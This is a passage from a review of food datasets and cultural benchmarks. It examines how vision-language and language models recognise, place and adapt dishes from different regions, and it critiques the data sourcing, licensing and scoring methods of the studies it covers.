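Magomere and colleagues say in their defence that they had no money to pay contributors and were open about the workload and purpose from the start. People from the communities did the recruiting and helped design the form, and some became co-authors. Contributors could ask for credit and could withdraw their entries. The team preferred volunteers to professional data workers partly because it wanted to reach older people and people with a wide range of incomes. They concede that talking to contributors about a dataset's purpose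 isn't enough to resolve the problem, and they intend to pay people if they expand the project.

These measures mostly concern how people joined, and contributors have much less control over what happens to their data afterwards. The team writes in the acknowledgments that "This data belongs to those who added to it", but released the dataset under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even for profit, if they give credit. The upload form had asked people to share their photographs for a narrower use, "research (non-commercial) purposes". The terms of use do forbid using the data to write prompts that generate training material. If a contributor withdraws an entry, copies that other people have already downloaded will still contain it.

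A stricter licence would also restrict outside researchers, who can test commercial models on World Wide Dishes because it is open. Contributors joined in the hope that someone would expose and fix the models' failings. Hall and colleagues mention licences that assign ownership to the community, but these work only if the origin of every item is clear, which was the hardest requirement for this team to meet. Àfọ̀njá asks anyone planning a larger collection whether the community or the funder will own the result.

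### Other local collections

*What's Not on the Plate?* (Gogoi, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that paid 338 rural women in eastern and northeastern India for 1,060 recipes. The women came from ten language communities, and each recorded two to five recipes in an app, earning 750 rupees per recipe. Payments for the whole project came to about 795,000 rupees, or roughly $9,000. The app worked offline and needed little reading, since the women could speak their instructions and photograph each step. The collection includes 11,398 images and 46 hours of audio. World Wide Dishes covers more countries but has far less about each dish.

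Many of the women didn't believe at first that anyone would pay for recipes, and local coordinators had to reassure them. The team also struggled to set fair payments, because some dishes were simple while others took hours of work and an early-morning foraging trip. The collection missed many dishes whose ingredients were out of season. Scraping can collect such dishes at any time of year, if someone posted them when they were available. Gogoi and colleagues suggest using the recipes to train translation systems and cooking assistants. The fee pays the women for recording a recipe but doesn't by itself give them a say in those later uses.

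Smaller collections have existed for years. In 2018, the Nigerian volunteer group AI Saturdays Lagos gathered pictures of local food for *CHOWNET*. Àfọ̀njá and one other person led the labelling. From 568 submissions, the group kept 118 images after removing duplicates, blurry pictures and those with privacy or copyright problems. The images have 99 different labels, so most foods have too few examples to train a model from scratch, but the collection can still serve as a small test.

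Other datasets of African food cover local dishes but take their pictures from the internet. For *African Foods Datasets* (2023), Ataguba, Ogbuju and colleagues took images of six Ghanaian and Cameroonian foods from Google Images and other sites, and cut frames from YouTube and Facebook videos with the page owners' permission. The makers weren't based in either country. In *African foods for deep learning-based food recognition systems dataset*, Ataguba, Ezekiel and colleagues (2024) give addresses at universities in Nigeria and Canada. For *Nigerian Food Dataset*, Osadebey, Oyefusi and Udeogu (2024) used a script to download pictures of ten Nigerian foods from Bing.

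Scraping of this kind can be slow. *mid-DeepLabv3+* began with the 42 foods that Cameroonians eat most and downloaded about 50,000 images, of which 3,067 remained after cleaning. It then outlined the food in each picture by hand and dropped the foods with very few examples, which left 1,241 images, about 2.5% of the original download.

| Collection | Source of the material | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
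| World Wide Dishes | Unpaid volunteers, with added web images | 765 dishes, 372 images | Mainly testing models |
| Indian recipes (Gogoi and colleagues) | Rural women, paid per recipe | 1,060 recipes, 11,398 images | Recipe archive, proposed for training |
| CHOWNET | Community submissions in Nigeria | 118 images | Detecting and captioning food |
| African Foods Datasets | Websites and video frames | About 1,660 images of six foods | Training classifiers |
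| CamerFood10 (*mid-DeepLabv3+*) | Search engines and social media | 1,241 images | Locating food in pictures to assess diets |

Some newer projects mix the two approaches. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of picture questions in African languages with food among its categories, annotators follow guidelines to look for images relevant to their own culture on the photo sites Flickr and Unsplash, so they can ask only about dishes that someone has already photographed and shared under a suitable licence. Photographs that people take themselves may include more everyday cooking. In *MM-Food-100K*, for example, 46,555 of the 100,000 pictures show homemade food and 35,461 show restaurant food.

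Researchers have trained models on some of the scraped African collections. *mid-DeepLabv3+* used 1,032 of its 1,241 images for training. *An Explorative Analysis of SVM Classifier and ResNet50 Architecture on African Food* (2025) used 70% of the Ghana and Cameroon pictures to train models to tell the six foods apart. Its training set had 142 pictures of ekwang, a Cameroonian dish, and 274 of palm nut soup, far fewer than Food-101's 1,000 pictures per dish.

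## Tests of whether models recognise dishes in photographs

Skewed training data would matter less if models could still recognise dishes that are rarely photographed. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that they give to many models in the same way. In a typical food question, the model must name a dish or its place of origin from a photograph.

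### How researchers build and score a test

To build a recognition benchmark, researchers collect pictures of each dish on a list and decide how models may answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 50% with yes/no questions. Without options, guessing is almost never right, but the researchers have to decide which spellings and alternative names to accept.

The wrong options also affect how hard a question is. If a picture shows a dumpling and the other options are soups, a model can answer correctly without knowing the dish. For WorldCuisines, Winata and colleagues gave each question five options, so guessing scores 20%. Two of the wrong options come from the same narrow category as the right one, one comes from a broader category, and one can come from anywhere on the list. For a picture of egg foo young, a Chinese omelette, the wrong options included chawanmushi,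 a Japanese egg custard, and rolex, a Ugandan omelette rolled in flatbread.

Tests usually report the share of all questions that a model gets right as their main result, and a cuisine with few dishes barely affects that average. CulturalMenuBench, for example, has seven dishes from Anhui among its 587, so a model that failed on all seven would lose only about one point on an average over dishes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 3.4% of the benchmark's four-option questions wrong overall but 13.7% of the Vietnamese ones. Reporting accuracy separately for each cuisine reveals gaps like this, but the scores for small groups are rough, because one dish out of seven changes the score by about 14 points.

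Even a detailed breakdown covers only the topics in the questions. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, argue that tests often reduce culture to naming objects. One of their examples, from a general cultural benchmark, is a picture of a Philippine rice cake. The questions about the picture cover the cake's name and when people sell it, but not who makes it, whether they make it at home, or whether it has a religious meaning.

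### Early tests

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Food-500 Cap*, used 50 photographs of each of 494 foods and had models pick the right name for each photograph from the full list. The best model, CLIP, scored just over 40%. It correctly named every picture of bandeja paisa, a Colombian platter, but none of the pictures for nearly a tenth of the foods. All the models did better on Western and Latin American dishes than on Asian ones.

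The researchers suspected that the models had seen fewer pictures of Asian food, but they didn't count them. It is less likely that Asian dishes are harder to tell apart, because a program trained on real photographs from the researchers' own balanced collection was fairly even in accuracy across regions. The Latin American result fits the idea of fewer pictures less well, since Basu and colleagues found that South America accounted for under 2% of the locations in English captions, although their count left out food. Names may matter as well as pictures, because the models had to match photographs to labels such as "aburaage", a Japanese fried tofu, which English captions probably seldom use.

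For *FoodieQA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted pictures that no model could have seen in training, so they asked people in China for photographs that existed only on their own phones or cameras, and kept 389. For 171 questions, they also tested models with web photographs of the same dishes, and three models scored between 1.5 and 4 points higher with those. The models may have done better because they had seen the web photographs before, or because those photographs were clearer.

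People scored 92% on questions that required comparing four photographs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86% and the best open model 51%. None of the models did especially well on Sichuan food, although it is one of China's most popular cuisines and presumably has plenty of pictures online.

### What happens when the prompt mentions a place

Winata and colleagues tested whether models could name a dish and say where it comes from. They wrote the questions in 23 languages, seven of them in two forms, such as formal and casual Korean, which makes 30 varieties. The larger test set has 60,000 questions, but each version of the test uses only about 500 pictures, repeated in every variety, so the number of pictures is the better guide to how much food the test covers.

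The naming questions came in three versions. One gave only the picture. Another added a true location, for example asking for the common name of coxinha, a Brazilian snack, "in Brazil". The last added a misleading one. For example, the prompt with the picture of egg foo young mentioned a lunch at a Japanese restaurant the day before, then asked for the name of the dish the user was about to eat. The options included chawanmushi, a Japanese custard.

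| Model and format | No location | True location | Misleading location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five options | 88.5% | 91.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, no options | 21.9% | 37.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, five options | 77.7% | 82.9% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, no options | 16.9% | 23.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini, five options | 72.8% | 81.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, no options | 10.3% | 20.9% | 5.7% |

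A true location helped all three models in both formats, especially without options. A model that can't name a dish from the picture alone may manage once the country narrows the possibilities. The misleading location lowered GPT-4o's score by about six points with options and by seven without them, the latter a loss of a third of its correct answers. The team seems to have sampled the pictures for each version separately, so small differences may come from the dishes themselves.

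The low scores when models had no options to choose from partly reflect strict marking. An answer counted only if it matched one of the listed names, in any language. This probably penalises dishes whose names have several English spellings, which would include many dishes named in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

When GPT-4o had answer options, it correctly identified where dishes come from 66.5% of the time, which was less often than it named them correctly. Without options, it did better on places (37.1%) than on names (21.9%). There are far fewer countries than dishes, so a rough idea of the food is more likely to be enough to get the country right.

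Winata and colleagues also broke the results down by the language of the question. Models did worse in languages with little digital text when they had to write their own answers, but the differences were much smaller when they could choose from a list of options. The researchers suggest that part of the difficulty may be in writing the answer rather than recognising the food. Because the same pictures appear in every language, a low score in Yoruba does not measure how well models know Yoruba cooking.

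### Matching a dish and placing it in a region

CulturalMenuBench separates recognising a dish from knowing which regional cuisine it belongs to. Zeng and colleagues started with 239,686 recipes from MeishiChina, a Chinese site where home cooks post recipes. Removing duplicates and incomplete entries left 88,723. They then selected 587 dishes they considered typical of a cuisine and that had at least five clearly photographed cooking steps. Of these, 200 are Chinese and 387 come from nine other countries.

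Each dish has a photograph of the finished food, photographs of the steps, an ingredient list and a written method. The researchers turned these into matching questions, such as whether a photograph goes with a name or set of ingredients. They wrote 4,870 yes/no questions and 4,085 four-option questions, in ten languages, and tested twelve models.

Leading models scored 94% to 97% on the four-option questions. Every model scored 10 to 24 points lower on the yes/no questions, even though a guess is twice as likely to be right.

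To compare question formats with different chance levels, suppose a model identifies the correct answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score, (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on questions with four options, or 95% after correcting for guessing ((0.962 − 0.25) / 0.75). It scored 72.5% on yes/no questions, but the same correction reduces that to 45% ((0.725 − 0.5) / 0.5), less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

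| Model | Four options | Corrected | Yes/no | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 94% | 81.4% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 96% | 78.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 93% | 78.2% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 95% | 72.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.7% | 93% | 70.7% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.8% | 72% | 69.0% | 38% |
| Gemma4-26B | 88.4% | 85% | 64.4% | 29% |

Claude can't know both 95% and 45% of roughly the same material, so the formula must be wrong to assume that models either know an answer or guess. With four options, a model can succeed by ruling out three, or by picking the best of four weak candidates. On a yes/no question, it has to judge one pairing with nothing to compare it with. The models also leaned towards "no", giving that answer 58% to 65% of the time when it was correct for half the questions. The five people who tried 350 of the questions had the same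 tendency, but still averaged 86.9%, or 74% after correction.

Changing the format therefore makes it hard to say how much a model knows about food. For the regional test, Zeng and colleagues kept four options but asked which regional cuisine a dish belonged to. They showed models 189 Chinese dishes, each once as a finished dish and once as cooking steps, and drew the options from a set of sixteen cuisines. Of the eight models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 56.1%, or 41% after correction. GPT-5 later reached 57.1% when the researchers let it reason for longer.

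Those figures are averages across the two kinds of picture. On pictures of finished dishes alone, which are closer to what a user would photograph, Claude scored 60.3% and Kimi 59.8%.

People also found the task difficult. Five people with knowledge of Chinese food answered 100 of the questions and scored between 55% and 65%, with an average of 61%. Their majority answers scored 69%, and the researchers compare the models with this higher figure. But each model answered alone, so the individual average is a fairer comparison, and the best models scored about five points below it. The five people often disagreed, which suggests that some dishes have more than one defensible answer.

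Scores vary widely around the average, from 78% for Sichuan to 19% for Anhui. Shandong, at 30%, is a more reliable example of a low score than Anhui because its score is based on 32 dishes, while Anhui's is based on seven.

The researchers attribute this pattern to appearance. Red chilli oil makes many Sichuan dishes easy to spot, while Anhui's braised ham and bamboo shoots have no such marker. That is plausible, but Sichuan food is also very popular, so models may have seen more of it in training. The researchers measured neither how distinctive the dishes look nor how often they occur in the data, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The weak Sichuan results in *FoodieQA* count against popularity as a full explanation, although that test used older models and also asked about topics such as flavour.

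Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the models' mistakes were between related cuisines. They grouped the sixteen cuisines into five families of related traditions, reasoning that a model with partial knowledge would tend to confuse cuisines within a family. Between 10% and 22% of the errors were within a family, close to the 18% they calculated for random guessing. They conclude that the models' wrong answers resemble guesses.

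However, the paper also reports that at least one of the three wrong options came from the same family as the right answer. If so, random errors would have stayed within the family about a third of the time, and the models were avoiding related cuisines, which would be strange. Until the two descriptions are reconciled, the comparison with guessing is weak evidence.

### Whether missing data explains the regional gap

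Three models scored higher when the researchers replaced the picture of each of the 189 dishes with its name, after removing any words that revealed the cuisine. GPT-5 rose from 58.2% to 69.8%, Qwen3.6-Plus from 51.3% to 68.8% and Kimi K2.6 from 59.8% to 67.2%. This seems to count against a lack of training data, which is an obvious explanation for the poor regional scores. Giving GPT-5 the picture along with the name didn't help it further, and telling it to reason step by step from the picture added less than two points.

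Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't reliably recall it when shown a picture. Their results only partly support this. Replacing the picture with the dish's name cut GPT-5's error rate by about 12 percentage points, but 30% of its answers were still wrong. Some of those errors may come from disputable labels, and others from dishes the model knows little about.

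Skewed data could also explain why models do better with a dish's name than with its picture. A model may have read many times that a dish comes from Anhui but seen few photographs captioned with the dish's name.

A better test is to look for the gap in a cuisine that the web documents heavily. The researchers collected 50 Italian dishes from GialloZafferano, an Italian recipe site, and asked four models to identify each dish and then its region of Italy, choosing from four options each time.

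| Model | Identifying the Italian dish | Placing it in an Italian region | Placing Chinese dishes, finished-dish photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 80% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 68% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 56% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98% | 60% | 48.1% |

All four models were 16 to 38 points worse at identifying an Italian dish's region than at identifying the dish, so the gap doesn't depend on a cuisine being non-Western or poorly documented. In general, regions seem to be harder to identify than dishes, perhaps because captions include a dish's name more often than its province.

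But all four models also placed Italian dishes more accurately than Chinese ones, GPT-5.1 by 32 points. That difference could come from better data on Italy, an easier set of regions, or dishes more closely tied to one place. With 50 dishes, each is worth two points, and sampling error alone could shift a score by six or seven points. The Italian test shows that a gap can appear without missing data, but it leaves open whether missing data makes the gap larger.

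GPT-5 did about equally well on yes/no questions about Chinese dishes (79.1%) and non-Chinese dishes (78.3%), which also seems to count against a large effect from missing data. However, Chinese food is well documented, and the non-Chinese group mixes Italian and French dishes with Thai and Vietnamese ones. By language, the scores were 84.8% for Italian and 83.4% for French, but 73.2% for both Korean and Thai. Each cuisine's questions were in its own language, so weaker language skills may explain part of that difference.

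None of the benchmark's ten languages is African. Equal scores for its two halves therefore reveal little about the cuisines with the least data.

The source of the dishes further limits the comparison. All 587 come from a Chinese platform, so the foreign ones are versions made by cooks in China. The researchers say they chose this deliberately because real cooks adapt dishes, and they added the Italian test partly to check its effect. An audit removed 25 dishes with the wrong origin, including a "Mexican bread" that is really a product of Chinese bakeries. When a recipe differs greatly from the original, a model may reasonably fail to match it with its supposed country. GPT-5 therefore scored equally on Chinese dishes and on foreign dishes as adapted in China.

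### Pictures that mix several cultures

Most benchmarks show one dish in a neutral or familiar setting, but people also eat Indian food in London and put Korean and Italian dishes on one table. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) studied such mixtures in *World in a Frame*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, using 247 dishes from 30 countries. They took most of the pictures from WorldCuisines and World Wide Dishes and used image-editing models to put the dishes on a white background, next to another dish, or in front of streets and landmarks on five continents. After people checked the edited pictures, ten models had to name the dish and its country without a list of options.

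The supplement to *World in a Frame* gives these results for GPT-5:

| Picture | Correct dish name | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| One dish, white background | 37.9% | 48.7% |
| Two dishes, white background | 37.1% | 45.0% |
| One dish, street or landmark behind it | 19.9% | 25.0% |
| Two dishes, street or landmark behind them | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| Real photograph, cropped to one dish | 63.5% | 87.7% |
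| Real photograph, several dishes from one country | 61.7% | 90.4% |
| Real photograph, dishes from different countries | 51.9% | 75.0% |

In the edited pictures, adding a second dish made little difference, but adding a street or landmark roughly halved GPT-5's scores. Models did best when the background came from the dish's own country and worst when it came from another continent. Across the ten models, adding a second dish or a background changed 15% of the country answers to the country of the added element and another 12% to a different country on the same continent.

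To check whether clutter alone explained the effect, Kim and colleagues tried adding an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear. These objects generally did no more harm than the cultural elements and often did less, so the models were responding at least partly to signs of place.

The effect also appeared in a smaller test with 100 real photographs, each showing more than one dish. GPT-5's country score was 15 points lower when the dishes came from different countries than when they came from the same one. Its scores were far higher than on the edited pictures, possibly because editing removed useful detail, or because the 219 foods in the real photographs came from only ten countries and included more familiar dishes.

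Wrong labels probably lowered the scores too. The published dish list puts edikang ikong, a Nigerian soup, under Germany; khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, under Sudan; and karaage, Japanese fried chicken, under Kenya. These labels may record where a contributor lives or eats the dish. But the researchers asked which country the food is "most closely associated with" and accepted only the listed one, so a model that answered Nigeria for edikang ikong would have been marked wrong.

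Some of the names are phonetic spellings, such as "Jum-buh-lie-ahh" for jambalaya. The scoring compared strings of letters, so the ordinary spelling would be marked wrong unless the researchers had also recorded it. Sudan has only four dishes on the list. One is khachapuri and another is a "vanille cake", which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified as the similar-looking Austrian Gugelhupf, so the score for Sudan means very little. The comparison between backgrounds is more reliable, because each dish kept the same label against every background.

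Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, found a similar weakness with a simpler change. They pasted a flag or landmark from another country into the corner of a picture, where it took up no more than a fifth of the width or height. Their test covered 243 items from 57 countries, 181 of them foods and the rest clothes and musical instruments. A flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and a landmark by up to 6.9. Blending the flag or landmark into the scene with an image generator caused about twice the average loss that pasting did.

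Models that were less accurate on a region's dishes also tended, when they got the country wrong, to name the country of the flag or landmark in the photograph more often. That fits the idea that a model relies on context when it doesn't recognise the food. If so, under-representation in training data could do more harm with ordinary photographs, which are full of context, than in a test with plain backgrounds. But the pattern is a correlation, and the study did not measure how often the dishes occurred in training data.

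### African, South Asian and Latin American dishes

In Kim and colleagues' CultureMix benchmark, when models placed a single dish in the wrong country, they often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American dishes to the United States. This resembles the preference for frequent names that Chan and colleagues found when they asked models to compare countries.

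In the breakdown by country, India was among the countries with the highest accuracy, but a model that answered "India" for every curry would get all the Indian curries right and all the Nepali and Pakistani ones wrong. A high score for a country can therefore come partly from the model choosing it too often. To show whether this happened, researchers need to report which wrong answers the model gave as well as how many.

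The results for South Asian food are mixed. India scored well in that test, but Indian dishes made up 24.7% of the CulturalMenuBench questions that both GPT-5.1 and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano got wrong, compared with 11.8% of the data. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to many curries looking alike. Translation may also have contributed. Only 80% of Indian dish names passed the first check of their translation from Chinese, compared with 90% of all dish names, although the team corrected the failures before release.

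For Africa, *Afri-MCQA* (January 2026) contains about 7,500 questions written by native speakers of 15 languages in 12 countries. Its main scores combine food with nine other subjects. All the models did worse without multiple-choice options, even in English and even when the prompt named the country. Some small open models scored close to zero without options in African languages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in those languages as in English.

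The researchers also gave the models simple language tasks that needed no cultural knowledge, and the models again did much worse in African languages than in English. Some of the failures on photographs therefore come from not understanding the question. Training on more text in African languages could fix that, but the model might still not recognise the food.

Latin American dishes did well in *Food-500 Cap*, but that result is from 2023. Kim and colleagues include only ten Latin American dishes, all from Mexico, so their breakdown can't show whether the advantage lasted or extended to countries such as Bolivia or Honduras.

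Former Soviet countries provide another comparison, because some have far more material online than others. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) tested whether two open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, could name dishes from pictures, and they rarely got more than 20% right. Asked in Russian, Llama named 22% of the Tajik dishes, 17% of the Georgian ones, 11% of the Russian ones and none of the Estonian ones. Russian cooking presumably has the most Russian-language material of the four, yet Llama was only half as accurate on it as on Tajik food. The order is uncertain, because scores for small countries may depend on a handful of dishes, and a few famous ones could raise a country's result. Still, the amount of material about a country's food was not enough to predict how well these models would recognise it.

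## Tests of what language models know about food

Text-only tests can show what a model knows about a dish whether or not it can recognise a picture of it. Models may score higher on these tests than on photographs, as three models did when Zeng and colleagues gave them the names of Chinese dishes instead of pictures. Researchers mostly ask models to choose between answers that fit different cultures, to fill in a dish's ingredients or origin, or to write a recipe.

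### Choosing the answer that fits the culture

*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) contains 184 questions about utensils, tipping and other food customs. Each has one answer that fits the United States and one that fits another country, usually China, Japan or India. One is about when people drink soup during a meal. The American answer is before the main dish, and the Chinese answer is after it. Another version hints at China by mentioning Cantonese seafood soup, and a further version names the country.

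The researchers tested seven small models released between 2018 and 2021, after training them on a standard set of common-sense questions. When a question gave no hint of a country, six of the models chose the American answer more than half the time. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, chose it 90% of the time. It was right on all 13 questions that named the United States or one of its cities. On the 70 that named another place, it still chose the American answer about three quarters of the time, so it scored only 23%, where guessing would score 50%.

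Palta and Rudinger suspect that the models learned this from English text written for Americans. The common-sense questions could have carried American assumptions too, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. Many of the study's own test questions differ only in the name of a dish or city, so the 184 questions amount to fewer than 184 independent tests. Current chatbots are far more capable than these models, and the percentages are out of date. The design is still useful because it shows what a model assumes when a user doesn't mention a country.

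### Filling in ingredients and origins

Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, gave models sentences such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with" and left the ingredient blank. They took the dishes and ingredients from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. For each dish, they ranked every ingredient in the dataset by the probability the model assigned to it.

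The score, called average precision, is higher when a model ranks the listed ingredients near the top. For each correct ingredient, the program calculates the share of ingredients up to that rank that are correct, then averages those shares. If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%.

The English version tested models from BERT (2018) to Llama 3 (2024) on 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. Llama 3 scored 31.0%. The basic version of BERT scored 12.6%, slightly less than the 13.3% it would have scored by always guessing the ten most common ingredients.

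In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 scored highest on Iranian dishes (46%), followed by Indian (38%) and American (37%), though only 21 of the dishes were Iranian. It scored 30% on Italian dishes, about the same as on Chinese ones. It scored lowest on Russian dishes, at 12%, barely above the 11% for the fixed guess. These figures are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that the models have a pronounced bias towards American food.

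When Llama 3 gave a wrong ingredient for an Italian dish, it was pasta 47% of the time, and for French dishes it was butter 45% of the time. The model seems to have identified roughly where a dish came from and defaulted to that country's best-known ingredient, a form of flattening that affected even two of the world's best-documented cuisines.

The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.13) between Llama 3's score for a country and the number of dishes that country had in their dataset. They infer that a model's knowledge of a cuisine isn't directly related to the amount of training data about it. But the number of dishes in Wikidata is a poor measure of how often those dishes appear in a model's training data.

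Magomere and colleagues asked similar questions about the 765 dishes that volunteers contributed to World Wide Dishes. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They first asked each model to name a dish's country from the dish's local name. In the other questions, they gave the country and asked when people eat the dish, what type of dish it is, which utensils they use and what its main ingredients are.

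For those questions, the score is the number of items on both the model's list and the contributor's, divided by the number of different items across the two lists. If a contributor listed spinach, palm oil and salt, and a model answered palm oil, salt, onion and rice, the score would be 2/5, or 40%. The table shows percentage scores for GPT-3.5, then for the larger Llama 3 model. It leaves out Oceania, which has only three dishes.

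| Question | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 61 / 50 | 96 / 92 | 91 / 79 | 93 / 87 | 98 / 91 |
| Time of day | 51 / 45 | 52 / 49 | 58 / 49 | 55 / 50 | 49 / 49 |
| Type of dish | 39 / 36 | 46 / 46 | 57 / 43 | 52 / 52 | 49 / 58 |
| Utensils | 34 / 33 | 50 / 46 | 61 / 55 | 58 / 55 | 59 / 56 |
| Ingredients | 34 / 33 | 40 / 38 | 32 / 34 | 41 / 40 | 46 / 38 |

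The models did much worse on African dishes when they had to name the country, but only slightly worse when they had to list ingredients. GPT-3.5 even did a little better on ingredients for African dishes than for European ones. Being given the country probably helped, since a model with no training data about a Cameroonian soup can still list palm oil, onions and salt and get partial credit.

The gap in naming countries is large enough to take seriously, but less training data may not be its only cause. Many of the African dishes in the collection are local, while the much smaller European set may include a larger share of famous ones. Many African dishes are also eaten in more than one country, and a model got credit only for naming a country that contributors had listed.

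Part of the gap in utensils may come from how the researchers marked the answers. The form offered "fingers", "right hand" and "left hand" as separate answers, and the researchers merged only the last two. A model that answered "right hand" for a dish whose contributor had ticked "fingers" would apparently have been marked wrong, which would mostly affect places where people eat with their hands.

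The models sometimes labelled a dish as nonexistent. The smaller Llama 3 called *aliwa tizalfawen*, from Algeria, "fictional" but still described it as a stew of lamb or beef with dried fruit. Such answers were rare, at about 1% of African dishes for each model. The larger Llama 3 had higher rates for Europe and North America, but one or two dishes accounted for them. Phrases indicating unfamiliarity, such as "not a known dish", were more clearly concentrated among African dishes. GPT-3.5 used them for 6.2% of African dishes, 0.2% of Asian dishes and no European dishes.

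### Writing and adapting recipes

*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared how people and language models adapt a dish from one country to another. The human recipes came from GlobalFusion, a dataset of 500 dishes that the researchers had used before. It has recipes from each dish's country of origin, such as Moroccan couscous, and variations from other countries, such as Jamaican couscous. The recipes cover 130 countries, with an average of 19 countries per dish.

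The researchers asked eight open models, released between 2023 and 2025, for the same adaptations. In a typical prompt, they asked for a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous, with a title, ingredients and instructions in English. They added a word such as "traditional" or "creative" to some prompts. The models produced about 1.3 million usable recipes.

To measure how far an adaptation departs from the original, the researchers counted the words in the cooking instructions. Let P be the share of each word in the original recipes, Q its share in the adaptation, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

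½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

which is 0 when the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. The researchers used this quantity directly as one score and calculated four others:

- the share of words that newly appear or disappear;
- the share of original recipes that are further from the adaptation than a set threshold;
- the share of word pairs in the adaptation that never occur together in the originals;
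- how much the words found in both change the company they keep.

They then checked whether these scores rise with the cultural distance between the two countries, measured by geography, language, religion and answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In human recipes, the scores did rise with distance, most strongly those based on the threshold and on new word pairs. In the models' recipes, more distant countries tended to have fewer new word pairs. The threshold score also fell with distance for most models and had a negligible link with it for the rest. Only the count of new words followed distance about as well as it did in human recipes, where it had the weakest link with distance of all the scores.

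Carichon and colleagues conclude that the models produce novelty without basing it on culture. Larger, newer and multilingual models did no better, and asking for a "traditional" recipe instead of a "creative" one made little difference.

The measurements may explain part of this result. The models' recipes differed from the human ones even when the prompt asked for a dish from its own country. When asked for something creative, the two Qwen models scored above 0.99 out of 1 on the threshold measure. A score already near its maximum for a neighbouring country can't rise much for a distant one. Because the method compares words, it also counts a model's habitual phrasing as divergence, even if the cooking is the same.

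The comparison of ingredients doesn't depend on phrasing in the same way. People who adapted a dish kept nearly all its original ingredients, while models dropped many of them. The share of ingredients that models kept doesn't divide neatly between Western and non-Western regions. Averaged over the six models that followed instructions properly, it was 70% for dishes from the Middle East, 73% for South America, 79% for both Europe and Africa, 83% for Asia and 85% for the Caribbean. The paper's text puts East Asia among the worst regions, but these figures place Asia as a whole near the top.

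Models also tended to use generic ingredients. About 30% of the recipes listed salt "to taste", and the researchers report that models replaced specific items such as Sichuan pepper with general ones. In the couscous example, the human recipe mixed Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's was mostly Jamaican. That may not be a failure, since someone who asks for a Jamaican version may want Jamaican flavours, and the prompt didn't specify how much of the Moroccan dish to keep.

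Recipe titles had the wrong country 25% to 50% of the time when the prompt left the country out, and 15% to 40% of the time when the prompt included it. The most common errors were replacing Taiwan or Japan with China, Tunisia with Morocco, and Spain with Italy or Mexico.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models, using a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and only the last one produces word probabilities. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. On three of the five scores, recipes from a dish's own country and adaptations from elsewhere were similar in the early and middle layers. They diverged in the last layers, and more so when a model processed human recipes than when it processed its own.

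Carichon and colleagues infer that models lose cultural information in the middle layers and recover only some of it. That is possible, but middle layers don't have to produce words, so the technique can miss information present in another form. The gap may be smaller for generated recipes only because those recipes differ less from one another to begin with.

GlobalFusion has more recipes from cuisines that are already well documented online, so the results for sparsely documented countries rest on less evidence. All the recipes were in English, including human-written ones that may be translations, so the results can't show how a model would adapt a dish in the cook's own language.

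### Which countries' food models treat as similar

Riabi and colleagues studied which foods two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, associate with each of 170 countries. They prompted each model about foods that are familiar or easy to get in a country and recorded the probability it gave to each of about 3,500 foods. A program then sorted the countries into 10 or 11 groups by how similar their probabilities were.

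The groups partly followed colonial history. For two countries on the same continent, the odds of being in the same group were 2.6 to 3.7 times as high if they had had the same colonial ruler. Former colonies of one power often share a language, which could produce the same pattern through the text written about them. The groups also split some countries that people commonly treat as one region, such as Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

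There were few links between groups, and the researchers conclude that the models don't reflect the spread of dishes such as pizza and biryani, which is evident in food-delivery orders. But their method was very unlikely to detect that spread. A dish that is popular everywhere makes every pair of countries more similar by about the same amount, so it doesn't make any two stand out as similar. The program also kept a link only if each country was among the other's ten closest matches, which removed most long-distance links. A more direct test would check whether the models give pizza a high probability in India or Oman.

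### Whose recipe counts as correct

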